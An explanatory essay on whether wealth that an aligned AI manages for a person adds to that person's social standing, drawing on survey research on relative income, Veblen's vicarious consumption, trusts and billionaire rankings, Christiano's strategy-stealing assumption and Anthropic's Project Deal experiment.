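# Do resources held by aligned AI count toward the status of the people it serves?

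## Status, shares of resources and AI that serves someone

Social status is a person's place in an informal ranking that other people maintain. It depends a good deal on wealth, and AI systems are taking over some of the work of managing wealth. When an AI holds money for someone, other people may treat the money as belonging to that person or to the AI, and this affects who ranks above whom. It also affects the argument that humanity should keep its share of the world's resources because people mind having less than others, including AI systems.

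Suppose two neighbours, Ines and Ruth, have the same salary, similar houses and equal savings, but Ines also has an AI that manages a fund of 50 million dollars for her. The AI picks the investments, votes the shares and tries to use the money as she would want. If the fund is legally hers and the neighbours know about it, most people would probably say she has higher status than Ruth, much as they would if a bank managed the money. This is less obvious if the AI keeps the money in its own account, or if Ines has never drawn on the fund and doesn't know what it contains.

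A principal is the person or group on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, acts. Ines is the AI's principal. An aligned AI here means one that tries to do what its principal wants, so it can serve a vain or greedy person, though some writers reserve the word for AI that does what is morally right. Ines's house and savings are direct holdings, since she owns and manages them with no AI in between. The fund is a proxy holding if other people credit it to her. Resources that an AI controls for its own ends, or for no human in particular, are independent AI holdings. No published work seems to address directly whether proxy holdings count toward the principal's status, so an answer has to draw on related subjects, mainly the economics of status and the theory of AI alignment.

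### Why growth cannot raise everyone's standing

In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) use the philosopher Joseph Heath's definition of status as an informal ranking that rests on "invidious comparison between individuals". People cannot buy status directly. Others confer it based on what they can see, and raising one person's rank means lowering someone else's.

A person's wealth rank is one plus the number of people who are richer. If growth doubles everyone's wealth, no rank changes, because the same people are still richer than each person. Uneven growth does change individual ranks, but among *n* people with no ties the ranks always add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so one person can move up only if others move down by the same number of places in total. An aligned AI that served everybody equally well could not change that total.

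Besides rank, another measure of standing comes from research on income and happiness, and Alfano and Maffettone also describe it: people may compare their income with the norm in some reference group. If everyone's income doubles, each person's ratio to the group average stays the same, so general growth doesn't improve relative position on this measure either. But the two measures can differ, because one enormous new fortune raises the average a lot while lowering each person below it by only one place.

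In the 1970s, the economist Fred Hirsch drew attention to positional goods, whose supply cannot expand to meet demand. Van Gogh's paintings are the extreme case, since a richer society has no more of them than a poor one and they still go to the highest bidders. Positional value is a broader idea. Something has it to the extent that its worth to its owner depends on how much the owner has compared with others. A house near a good school has some positional value, because a family can improve its children's chances of a place by spending more on housing, but if the whole town spends more, only prices rise.

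The school example also shows that people can care about their standing for defensive reasons, not merely out of envy. Alfano and Maffettone adopt Heath's observation that people with high status get better treatment from others, which improves most parts of their lives. They also rely on a 2015 review by the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues, which concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive because people across cultures pursue status for its own sake and failing to get it affects their health and mood.

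*AI and the Human Condition*, a 2026 Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, questions whether it would matter who owns the robots if AI could meet every material desire. Yet the essay also gives a good reason to think it might. Thompson grew up in a small town in Wisconsin, where taking a first flight at about the age of ten brought some status because many friends had never flown. Those friends were Thompson's comparison class, the people against whom someone measures their own standing. Social media has since shown everyone private jets and beach holidays, and people who are far richer than their grandparents feel poor.

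Alfano and Maffettone imagine that every household has a machine that makes any good for free. An 870-euro pair of trainers would no longer distinguish its owner, because anyone could have a copy. People who still wanted to stand out would turn to whatever remained scarce, above all other people's working hours, and so would keep paying for handmade things. They assume that the desire for status stays constant, so their argument shows that free goods would not satisfy that desire but cannot show that the desire would survive.

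### What people choose when they must choose

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published the classic survey on relative income in 1998. They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with identical prices. In the first, the respondent earned 50,000 dollars a year and other people earned 25,000. In the second, the respondent earned 100,000 and other people earned 200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead of others. Far fewer chose to have less holiday time in order to have more than others.

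A sample from one American school of public health is weak evidence about people in general. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the exercise in France and got mostly consistent results. In the largest check, *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany to make a similar choice, between 3,000 euros a month while others receive 2,000 and 4,000 while others receive 6,000. Respondents could also say they had no preference. The survey found that 32.8% chose the relative advantage and a larger share chose the larger sum.

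The German figure is lower even though the German respondents had to give up only a quarter of their income to be ahead, while the Harvard respondents had to give up half. Some of the gap may come from the added "no preference" option, and some from the smaller advantage, since the German respondents would have been one and a half times as rich as others and the Harvard respondents twice as rich. Behringer and colleagues also suspect that their figure is too low, because respondents who were short of money had a reason to take the larger sum whatever they felt about rank.

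More usefully, the researchers tested whether such answers have anything to do with comparison, since someone might pick the lower income for another reason, such as worry about the environment. They asked how far people agreed with three statements about comparing themselves with others, and averaged the answers into an index. People with high scores were significantly more likely to choose the relative advantage in income, and this link remained after the researchers allowed for satisfaction with income and leisure, belief in hard work and views on economic growth.

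A large minority of people, perhaps half in some groups, say they would pay for a better relative position. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to live on the lower income. People were also comparing themselves with other humans, and the German questionnaire defined "others" as average other persons in society. Neither that study nor the Harvard survey measured how people would feel about an AI that had more than they did, or about a neighbour whose AI had more than theirs.

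### The strategy-stealing assumption

The idea of a human share of resources comes from a different literature, concerned with who will steer the long-run future. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans would then determine at least 99% of what the universe eventually contains.

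Jessica Taylor had given an argument for this by symmetry. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, there are a hundred equal players, each can expect an equal portion, and the human groups end up with 99% between them. The argument works only if the groups really can keep pace, and that is the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. ("Stealing" here means copying.)

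Influence is flexible when its holders can decide later how to use it. Christiano includes this condition because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips can start making them today, but humans do better to gather things that keep their options open, such as money rather than a finished monument.

Ordinary people could copy the moves of a highly capable AI by using AIs of their own. Christiano writes that an aligned AI can do exactly what the unaligned one does, except that "the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". This matters for Ines because the account appears to belong to the AI, yet the example counts the money in it as part of the human 99%. In a comment under the post, Christiano describes the kind of instruction such an AI would follow, which is to make its principal money and then make sure that the principal remains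 in control of the company and its profits. The resources count as human-controlled because the principal controls the AI that manages them.

Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to reason with, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not manage to build aligned AI in the first place, and so would have none to hold resources for them. Another is that humans care about many things besides the distant future, and some of their money goes to competing for status with their neighbours. If humans put only a tenth of their resources toward the distant future, an unaligned AI that has 1% of all resources and puts in everything would get nearly 10% of the influence over it.

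In comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that an AI which defers to its user's mistakes will fall behind one that has no user to defer to. Another commenter accepted that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of everything and did not fight among themselves would probably keep it. But the commenter could not see how they would get to that position, since in the usual bad scenarios unaligned AIs take the majority. The 99% is best read as an assumption for reasoning about shares, not as a forecast.

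Economists who write about AI often count wealth the same way. In Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), AIs do all the investing and even the entrepreneurs are capital, but the resulting fortunes belong to the people whose money was invested. Trammell and Patel advise readers who care more about their "place in the future distribution" than about their absolute budget to start accumulating early, take unusual risks, and save almost everything if they reach the top. The rivals in that distribution are other people and their heirs. A commenter on the essay objects that AIs will probably come to own the capital themselves, and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. That objection is about who will own the capital, not about how to count wealth that an AI invests for somebody else.

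Christiano counts influence over the future, and Trammell and Patel count wealth. Neither measure was designed to capture status, and a person can have plenty of influence or wealth without anyone knowing. If Ines's neighbours have never heard of the fund, it gives her options but no status.

### The positional argument for keeping the human share

The human share is the fraction of all resources that counts as humanity's. Suppose that the world's resources grow from 100 units, all in human hands, to 10,000, of which humans hold 1,000 directly. People are ten times richer than before and their share has dropped to 10%. Anyone who cares only about absolute amounts should be delighted. An argument from standing gives a reason to object all the same:

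1. People value their standing relative to others, as well as the amount they have.
2. Resources held by AI lower the standing of humans.
3. So humanity should keep its proportion of the world's resources as the total grows.

The surveys give the opening premise fair support, but they also limit how much can be concluded from it. Many respondents preferred the larger income even when it left them with less than others, and no one in these studies had to weigh a loss of rank against a tenfold gain. Concern for status is one reason to keep the human share, to be weighed against whatever people would give up by keeping it.

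The claim that AI holdings lower human standing has much less support. It assumes that people compare themselves with AI systems and that what an AI holds counts as the AI's own in that comparison. The proxy view contradicts the second assumption for aligned AI. On this view, the 50 million dollars raise Ines's standing, and if Ruth has lost status, she has lost it relative to Ines, not a machine. Status has long worked like this. In 1899, Thorstein Veblen described how the idleness of servants added to the reputation of the household that kept them.

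The proxy view also changes the human share. If AIs hold the remaining 9,000 units, and 8,000 of those are for human principals who get full credit for them, humanity's share is 90% rather than 10%. Only the last 1,000 units, the independent AI holdings, still fit the premise as it stands. Whether the split between humans and AI then stops affecting status comparisons altogether depends partly on arithmetic. But full credit is a strong assumption, because Ruth and the other neighbours would have to see a fund that an AI runs from day to day as belonging to Ines.

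## When something held by an agent counts as the principal's own

Ruth has never seen the paperwork for Ines's fund. If she thinks of the 50 million dollars as Ines's money, she has probably worked that out from gossip, from how Ines spends, or from hearing her mention "my portfolio". The word "my" can refer to four different things:

- legal title: who owns the resource in law
- control: who can direct the resource or take it back
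- benefit: whose ends it serves
- public attribution: whom other people credit with it

All four usually point to the same person for the cash in someone's wallet, but they can point to different people when an agent manages something for a principal.

Only public attribution affects status directly, because other people can rank Ines only on what they believe about her. Title, control and benefit matter because people normally base those beliefs on them. They see a name on a deed, hear who gives the orders, or notice who lives in the big house, and conclude that the money is that person's.

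Warren Buffett's family is an example of wealth without attribution. His son Peter was in his twenties when he learned from a rich list that his father was a billionaire, according to a May 2026 headline on Fortune's *bloomberg billionaires list* page. Buffett already owned, controlled and benefited from the fortune, but it could not raise his standing with Peter until Peter knew about it.

The reverse seems to have happened with Wilbur Ross, the investor who became US commerce secretary in 2017. Bloomberg credited Ross with a portfolio of about 2.6 billion dollars, and Forbes concluded that nearly 2 billion of it did not exist. If Forbes was right, Ross could not have owned, controlled or enjoyed that money, yet it gave him the rank of a billionaire for as long as people believed he had it.

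### Trusts, companies and foundations

Most cases are less extreme, because at least one person really does have title, control or benefit. Four common arrangements divide them up differently.

| Arrangement | Legal title | Control | Benefit | Who usually gets credit for the wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family trust | Trustee | Trustee, within the terms of the trust | Beneficiary | Beneficiary |
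| Blind trust | Trustee | Trustee, who keeps the details secret | The person who set it up | The person who set it up |
| Company with hired managers | The company, which the shareholders own | Managers day to day, shareholders through their votes | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Charitable foundation | The foundation | Its board, which may include the donor | The causes it supports | Sometimes the donor, sometimes nobody |

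A trustee legally owns the trust's property but has to manage it for the beneficiary. People who call someone a "trust-fund kid" are treating the money as that person's, even though he or she may not be able to use it for years.

Forbes, which publishes probably the best-known wealth ranking, also seems to credit trust money to the people who benefit from it. *Forbes 2026 World's Billionaires List is here* (Scripps News, 2026) lists Alice Walton, an heir to the Walmart fortune, in 14th place with 134 billion dollars. The Office of Senator Sanders accuses the Waltons of using trusts for decades to pass down their fortune without paying estate or gift taxes, in a summary of proposed legislation titled *Estate Tax Bill 2023* (2023). This is a political opponent's account, and neither document gives the amount in trust today. But if much of the Walton money is in trusts, Forbes has not excluded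 it for that reason.

Politicians use blind trusts to avoid conflicts of interest. The trustee buys and sells without telling the politician what the trust contains. The politician gives up title, control and even knowledge of the assets, and keeps only the benefit. Voters would still regard a rich senator as rich after she put her wealth in a blind trust. So Ines can gain status from her fund without knowing what is in it, provided the neighbours know that it exists and that it is for her.

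Hired managers are in the opposite position, with much of the control and little of the benefit. Greg Abel is the chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, the company Buffett built. According to *Forbes 2026 billionaires list sets record with 3428 names* (Particle News, 2026), Buffett is 9th on the list with 149 billion dollars, while Abel appears only as one of 390 newcomers. If people credited wealth to whoever directs it, Abel would be near the top.

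Control does bring a different kind of status. Hinchliffe (2026), in *After Anthropic's IPO, Daniela Amodei is now the world's 15th richest woman*, reports that Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is the 15th richest woman on Bloomberg's index and 22nd on Fortune's list of the most powerful women. Because power and wealth are ranked separately, a manager can be high on a list of the powerful and absent from a list of the rich. Likewise, an AI that managed a large part of the economy might be seen as powerful while its principals were credited with the wealth.

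Foundations are harder to classify. The donor gives up legal ownership, and the money goes to good causes instead of the donor's own comforts, but the donor may still sit on the board and the foundation may bear the donor's name. Morin, a consultant, writes that Forbes's main ranking excludes anything people have donated to charitable foundations or donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities).

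The rule for what counts as a person's own can make a big difference to their measured wealth. Kerry Dolan, a Forbes editor responsible for wealth coverage, told Talking Biz News that the magazine did not count $28 billion of Microsoft stock that Bill Gates had given to the Gates Foundation. More than half of the 1,810 people on that year's Forbes list had far less than that in total.

In April 2026, Forbes did the opposite in a second ranking, True Net Worth, which adds donated money back "like you still own it". Forbes editor Randall Lane presented it at the TED conference (Good Good Good, *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away*, 2026). Gates goes from 108 billion dollars to 464 billion and from 19th place to 2nd. MacKenzie Scott, who has given away more than 26 billion dollars since 2019, goes from 84th to 26th.

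This is weaker evidence than it seems that people see a foundation's money as the donor's. Forbes calculated the figures by assuming that donors had kept the shares they gave away and had invested their cash gifts at market rates. Gates and Melinda French Gates have moved more than 60 billion dollars into the foundation, yet the ranking adds 356 billion to Gates's total. It measures how rich Gates would be if he had not made the gifts, not what the foundation has. Lane also wanted to encourage giving, and had shown the audience a Forbes rating in which only 31% of people viewed billionaires favourably. People can admire Gates for giving money away without thinking that he still has it.

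The credit weight is the fraction of AI-held resources, from 0 to 1, that observers credit to the principal. In its main ranking, Forbes in effect gives foundation money a weight of 0 and trust money a weight at or near 1. Ordinary observers probably give foundation money a weight above 0, especially when the donor is still in charge.

### Giving away the money and keeping the votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders may soon provide a clearer test of how much control matters. Each has pledged 80% of his or her equity in the company to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, points out that the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, so the founders have not yet given up the benefit of that equity. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) still counts all of it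 as theirs, multiplying their shares by the offering price of $83 and subtracting nothing for the pledge.

Anthropic's founders can keep their votes after they give their money away. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, but no economic rights. The founders own it through a joint company. To stay in that company, a founder needs to keep only 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had when Anthropic went public.

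At the offering price, a founder who kept just that 2% would have about 400 million dollars in Anthropic stock. That alone would not make the founder a billionaire, but the founder would still help cast the majority vote in a company worth 2 trillion dollars. This power is limited because a separate trust elects most of the board, and because the special share's votes split the same way as the public's if most of the founders cannot agree. Even so, people would probably consider such a founder much more powerful than rich.

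Benefit therefore seems to predict who gets credit for wealth better than control does. A politician who benefits from a blind trust still counts as rich despite not controlling it. A hired manager controls a company's assets but gets little of the benefit, and does not get credit for them. Control still matters as evidence, because people who see a donor running a foundation may suspect that the donor also benefits from it.

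### What an AI agent owns in law

An AI agent cannot hold legal title to property under current law, because an owner must be a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can hold legal rights. If money went into an aligned AI's bank account, as Christiano describes, the account's legal owner would have to be a person, company or trust. Legal scholars have discussed for more than thirty years whether this should change. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, traces the debate about legal personhood for AI back to a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum.

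Kolt uses the law of human agents to think about artificial ones. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of the American rules, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", which covers both benefit and control. The definition describes a relationship between two persons, so it fits an AI only by analogy. Still, Kolt finds the same problems in both settings, such as agents that know more than their principals or have too much discretion.

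In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks which methods the agent may use, whether it must report back, whether it can delegate work to other agents, and who is liable if someone gets hurt, but not whether the AI might keep the million.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) look at AI agents that work inside a user's online accounts, for example by comparing products or booking travel. They define a "delegation right" as the account holder's authority to let an automated proxy do this. The user can revoke that authority at any time, and the agent acts as the user's representative rather than as a new account holder and can do only what the user could do by hand. On these terms, the user keeps title and the account stays in the user's name, so other people can easily see whose money the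 agent is spending.

Zhang and Xu propose such a right but do not claim that users already have it everywhere. At present a platform may try to block automated access even when the user has authorised it, so a principal's control over an AI can depend on a company that is neither the principal nor the AI's developer. Zhang and Xu compare letting platforms decide, letting users decide, and requiring platforms to admit agents that meet certified standards for things like security and record-keeping. They favour certification.

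Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a report on an office marketplace in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, states that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". That is fair as a comment on rules designed for AI agents, such as rules on who should pay when one makes a terrible deal. But ordinary property law still applies where there is no special rule, and under it, what an agent buys most likely belongs to the person whose money it spent.

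### From one person's investor to everyone's

Ines's fund is the easiest AI case as long as the account is in her name, which gives her title. The AI makes every trade, but she has control because she can withdraw the money or dismiss the AI, provided she could really use those powers (owners may lose them gradually). The profits are hers too. Neighbours who know all this will credit her with the fund, and she gains standing over Ruth.

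The neighbours might admire Ines less than someone who had picked the same shares without help, but they could credit the AI with the skill and still agree that Ines is rich. Her position would change more if the AI moved the fund into a company with a meaningless name. She would own the company and still get the profits, but her fortune would be hidden from the neighbours unless someone told them who owned the company.

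A more puzzling trade in Project Deal began when an employee named Mikaela told the AI agent acting for her, a copy of Anthropic's model Claude, that it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. It chose 19 ping-pong balls and offered $3 to the agent selling them, which was also a copy of Claude and acted for another employee.

Mikaela's money was at stake, since Anthropic gave each participant 100 dollars and adjusted the final payment for whatever the agent had bought or sold. Legal title to the ping-pong balls therefore most likely went to Mikaela, or to Anthropic if Mikaela let the company have them. The people in the office control the balls, because Claude can't pick them up or throw them away. The agent chose the balls for itself, but nobody knows whether an AI can benefit from having them, while the staff clearly got some amusement out of them.

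Anthropic, however, publicly attributes the balls to Claude. It writes that it is keeping them in the office "on behalf of Claude", as if the company were the agent and the AI the principal. It is unclear which Claude this means, because the copy that bought the balls was working for Mikaela in one experiment, the copy that sold them was also a Claude, and Anthropic uses the name for a series of models.

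A gift of 3 dollars is too small to change anyone's wealth rank, though Mikaela may have gained a little standing as the person behind a funny story. If the gift had been 3 billion dollars, it would matter a great deal whose money people thought it was. Mikaela might have legal title to the fortune but get no standing from it because everyone called it Claude's. For purposes of status, the money would be an independent AI holding. That could change the first time Mikaela bought a house with it, because people would then see who benefited from the money.

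Suppose next that Ines dies, leaving instructions for the AI to keep managing the fund and to spend the income on restoring lighthouses. A dead person can't own property, so title passes to her estate and then perhaps to a trust. The AI may follow her wishes faithfully, but it is no longer her agent in the Restatement's sense, because she can't control it. If there are trustees, it now works under them. The fund serves the purpose Ines chose, but it benefits people who like lighthouses.

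People can still attribute something to a person who no longer owns or controls it. They still connect the Nobel Prizes with Alfred Nobel, who died in 1896. Ines's name might similarly gain some lasting honour, and her children might share in it. But the fund would raise a living person's wealth ranking only if that person could draw on it.

Some donors limit how long their money can last after they die. According to Good Good Good's report of Lane's talk, Buffett has required that his charitable money be spent within ten years of his death so that it does not sit in a foundation gathering interest. An AI with no such deadline could keep Ines's fund growing for centuries. Eventually hardly anyone would remember her, and the fund would look like a large fortune that an AI managed for no human in particular.

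The hardest case is an AI that serves all of humanity and so has about eight billion principals. A roughly similar case, though run by humans, is Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into the fund, worth around $50 billion at the last private price before the company went public. Sataua reports that the fund could support nonprofits or give money directly to specific groups of people. If everyone alive had an equal claim to it, each person's part would be worth about $6. The public does not own the shares and cannot direct them or take them back. Most observers would credit the fund to Anthropic, if to anyone. Being one of billions of possible beneficiaries does not noticeably raise a person's status.

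If an AI managed a much larger fund, enough for everyone to draw the same substantial sum, people might come to count that sum as part of each other's wealth. Even then, nobody's rank would change, just as it wouldn't if growth doubled everyone's wealth.

Each person's wealth relative to the average would change, though. Suppose average wealth in a town is $100,000, Ruth has $50,000 (half the average), and the local dentist has $400,000 (four times the average). If everyone gets credit for another $100,000, the average rises to $200,000. Ruth then has three quarters of the average and the dentist has two and a half times the average, so by this measure Ruth gains standing and the dentist loses some.

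Whoever directed such an AI might gain the most status. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board do so through a share with no economic rights, as Lichtenberg explains, so it gives them control without making them rich. People with final authority over a fund for all humanity would at least have the standing of the very powerful. If others suspected that the fund served its overseers first, they would also count the money as the overseers' own.

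Humanity might also gain status as a group. Norway's oil fund makes Norwegians as a whole look rich to foreigners, though it does not raise one Norwegian above another. Humanity as a whole has no foreigners to be compared with, so the only outsiders would be AIs with resources of their own.

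## Status gained through servants and dependants

One person can eat and wear only so much, so beyond a certain point a bigger fortune makes no visible difference to its owner's daily life. The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* that the rich therefore show their wealth by having other people consume for them.

Veblen called consumption vicarious when one person uses things up and another gains status from it. Servants consumed vicariously by wearing liveries (household uniforms) and living in spacious quarters. The lady of the house and the rest of the household did so through their food, clothes and furniture. Even rivals who came to a ball consumed on the host's behalf, because they ate what the host could not eat alone and saw how much there was.

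Vicarious leisure works in the same way, with time instead of goods. A footman who stands in a hall all day shows that his master can afford to feed and clothe someone who produces nothing. In lower-middle-class homes, Veblen saw husbands who had no leisure themselves and worked hard so that their wives could display some for the household. The wives were often busy, but Veblen thought much of their housework served mainly to show that they did not need to earn money.

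The master got the credit for his servants' luxuries partly because he paid for them and partly because of custom. Under the old patriarchal rule, dependants consumed luxuries only for their master's comfort or good name, so people saw a footman's silk stockings as a sign of the household's wealth rather than his own.

People also had to know whom the dependants served. Veblen wrote that a dependant's circumstances or dress must "point plainly to the master". At a feast, everyone knew who the host was. Retainers lived close to their patron so that people could see who kept them. When the audience grew too large for that, masters turned to uniforms and badges so that even strangers could tell whose servants they were.

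Veblen worked from observation and conjecture, without surveys or household accounts, and his passages on early "predatory" cultures are largely speculation. His account of how a patron gets the credit is more convincing because it fits many familiar cases, such as a company that seats its guests in a box at the opera.

### From footmen to AI

Applied to AI, Veblen's account suggests this argument:

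1. Observers read command over resources as a sign of rank.
2. When a dependant visibly spends resources, observers credit the patron.
3. An AI that acts for a person is like a dependant in this respect.
4. So the resources that an AI holds for a person add to that person's standing.

The conclusion covers everything the AI holds, but the premises support it only for spending that people can see. If Ines's AI keeps her 50 million dollars in index funds and never spends any of it, Ruth can't see the money as she could see a footman, so she would have to learn about it some other way.

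The link between resources and rank is fairly well established, but Veblen describes exceptions. Some gentlemen of high birth lacked the money to live up to it but still belonged to the lower ranks of the leisure class. A rich man also had to know good wine from bad, which added to his reputation partly because learning it took years that a working man didn't have. If an AI chose the wine for everybody, Ines's guests would not conclude from an excellent Burgundy that she had had time to study wine.

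Patrons did not always get full credit for what their dependants spent. According to Veblen, many retainers had some wealth of their own and counted only partly, or hardly at all, as consuming for the patron, so their credit weight was below 1. The same would probably happen with an AI with a reputation for running its own affairs. If it paid for a new concert hall, some people would thank Ines and others would thank the AI.

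An AI also has no livery to show the public whom it works for. When it books a table or buys shares in Ines's name, the restaurant and the broker know, but passers-by see nothing. If it buys land through an obscure company, even the seller may not know that it works for her.

The comparison between an AI and a dependant is the weakest part of the argument. Both act for someone else, but a footman's idleness impressed people because it was expensive. He needed food and lodging, and he could have been ploughing a field. An idle AI is weak evidence of wealth, since a program that isn't running costs almost nothing. Vicarious leisure therefore hardly carries over to AI.

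Vicarious consumption applies better to AI, because an AI at work uses electricity and computer chips. But an AI can't wear silk or eat a banquet, and a data centre looks much the same whoever it serves. The AI's most visible spending would be on things for Ines, such as a house or a party, and people would credit her with those anyway.

A footman's livery showed that one person served another, and Veblen notes that nearly everyone who had to wear livery came to dislike it as a badge of servility. By contrast, seeing a program obey its user does not show that the user ranks above anyone.

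### If a machine made everything free

Alfano and Maffettone's free-production device, the "all you can want machine," gives a stronger reason to think that AI servants would confer no rank. Their article is about whether people would still have jobs, but its argument applies equally to servants. They imagine the machine arriving in two phases.

In phase 1, only some people have the machine. Popular goods become free before unusual ones, because the early owners use it to make what most people like. Human work then becomes more expensive by comparison because of the Baumol effect. When workers in one industry become more productive, their wages rise, and other employers must raise wages to keep their staff. A string quartet still needs four players, so its concerts cost more. Alfano and Maffettone accept that demand for labour might fall during this phase.

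In phase 2, everyone has a machine. All goods and most services are free, firms have no reason to exist, and there are always more possessions than anyone wants.

People who want to stand out then seek other people's time, which stays scarce because each person still has only 24 hours in a day. Nobody would work in exchange for things that are already free, so people would ultimately trade their own time for one another's. They would still use money because a tailor, for example, might not want the customer's own services in return.

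On this view, human servants confer status, but AI servants do not. If Ines's AI cooks and serves a magnificent dinner, Ruth's AI can do the same next door. But when a human waiter serves Ines's dinner, nobody else can have that waiter's time that evening.

Alfano and Maffettone point out that their argument would fail if the machine could also copy human beings, because human time would then be plentiful too. This helps explain why AI servants would not confer rank in their scenario. Everyone can have a copy, and it matters that the servants are machines only because machines are easy to copy. An AI that few people could get might still confer rank, as the machine itself presumably would in phase 1, and so might an AI that held something scarce.

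As evidence that people already prize human work, they cite handmade furniture and clothes, which became luxuries once factories could make cheaper versions. They also cite Charles Tyrwhitt, a British shirtmaker that offers to embroider initials on machine-made shirts so that they look handmade. The shirts are an awkward example for them, because if an embroidered shirt impresses people as much as a handmade one, a buyer can get the status without using much of anybody's time.

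### Paying more because others can't have it

Two economists have tested whether things lose value when everybody can get them. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, start with a simple model in which people enjoy having what others want and can't get. Suppose Ines values an art print at *v* for its own sake, and the keenest person who has no chance to buy it values it at *w*. The print is then worth this much to Ines:

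*v* + *α* × max(*w* − *v*, 0)

Here *α* measures how much she enjoys other people's frustrated desire. If *v* is $5, *w* is $9 and *α* is 0.5, the print is worth $7 to her. If everyone can buy one, or if the people who can't would have paid less than $5, it is worth only $5. When she doesn't know what the others would pay, she goes by what she expects they would pay.

In the simplest of four experiments, 118 people in a laboratory wrote down the most they would pay for a T-shirt the researchers had designed for the study. Anyone whose offer beat a randomly drawn price got a shirt at that price, so participants were not competing with each other. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to pick one to three people who would have no chance to buy. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people couldn't.

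Another 274 people took part in auctions for a single T-shirt. Bids normally fall when there are fewer bidders, but barring some people at random raised the average bid by 78 cents. Barring the people who wanted the shirt least did not raise bids, as the model predicts, because the winner then had no reason to think a barred person wanted it more.

In the other two experiments, both online, people made offers for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. In one, 446 people each made offers when a coin toss might stop some or all of three others from buying. Those who knew the others wanted the print at least as much as they did offered 68 cents more when all three might be excluded than when only one might. Those who knew the others were no keener than they were did not raise their offers. In the other, the median offer among 100 people was $4 if everyone could buy and $6 if 40 of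 them, chosen at random, could not.

These results support the idea that a possession loses some of its appeal when nobody has to go without it. They are weaker evidence about status. The online participants were anonymous and no neighbour would know who had the print, so their higher offers must reflect private pleasure. In the laboratory, where everyone saw who lost the chance to buy, a wish to look good may have added to the effect. Results for small items such as a T-shirt also may not apply to a fortune.

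### Art by people and art by AI

In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, which Imas summarises in *What will be scarce?*, people bid for physical art prints after reading different descriptions of AI's part in making them. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made art and 21% to that of AI-generated art. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies are supposed to exist.

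The AI-generated prints still gained something from being exclusive, so AI output can sometimes set its owner apart. More importantly, the experiment was about things that AI makes, whereas Ines's AI only manages her fund. If it buys her the only copy of a print by a human artist, that print is just as exclusive as if she had bought it herself.

Other research finds a similar preference for human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same paintings as less beautiful and less valuable when labeled as made by AI. Similar effects appear with music and news headlines.

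People may not pay less for AI-generated work even when they say they would. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read part of a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) reports that readers who thought the story was by AI found it less authentic and less evocative. But both groups were willing to give up the same amount of their study pay to read the ending, even though 40% of participants said they would pay less for AI-generated work. Reading a story alone does not impress anyone, however, so people might still pay extra for human work that their guests will see.

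For human work to confer status, guests would need to know that a human made it. Researchers at Columbia Business School assembled 28 pictures, half of them minor works by famous artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations of their styles. People generally could not tell which were which, even when they felt sure. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* recounts a similar point Veblen made about a handmade silver spoon and a machine-made copy. Even if the two look identical, people value the handmade one more once they know which it is. A signature or certificate would identify a painting as human work, much as livery identified a footman as a household's servant.

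It is also uncertain whether free goods would lead people to spend more on human work. Imas thinks they would, partly because rich households already do. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for things like eating out, entertainment and education.

A comment under the essay, evidently by Philip Trammell, co-author of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, objects that the same pattern has probably held since the Dark Ages. People have become hundreds of times richer since then but spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors kept giving them new things to buy. Imas's essay partly answers this by arguing that most households were still too poor to turn down a cheap factory-made substitute. But if Trammell is right, new inventions could keep drawing money away from human servants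 and craftsmen, at least while those inventions are not free.

### Land, energy and computing power

Unlike the "all you can want machine", which makes things out of nothing, real AI needs land for data centres, electricity and chips. Whoever holds these has something their neighbours can't get by asking for it. Imas accepts in a footnote that land, energy and computing power may stay scarce alongside human labour and take up much of people's income.

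Electricity is already a constraint in some places. Durand (2026) reports in *Who Gets the Grid?* that pending requests to connect to Ontario's grid could total more than 10,000 megawatts, while the province's recent peak demand was about 25,000. Durand cautions that these are only requests, and that data centres do other work besides AI. But the province still has to choose who gets power, which it would not have to do if there were enough for everyone.

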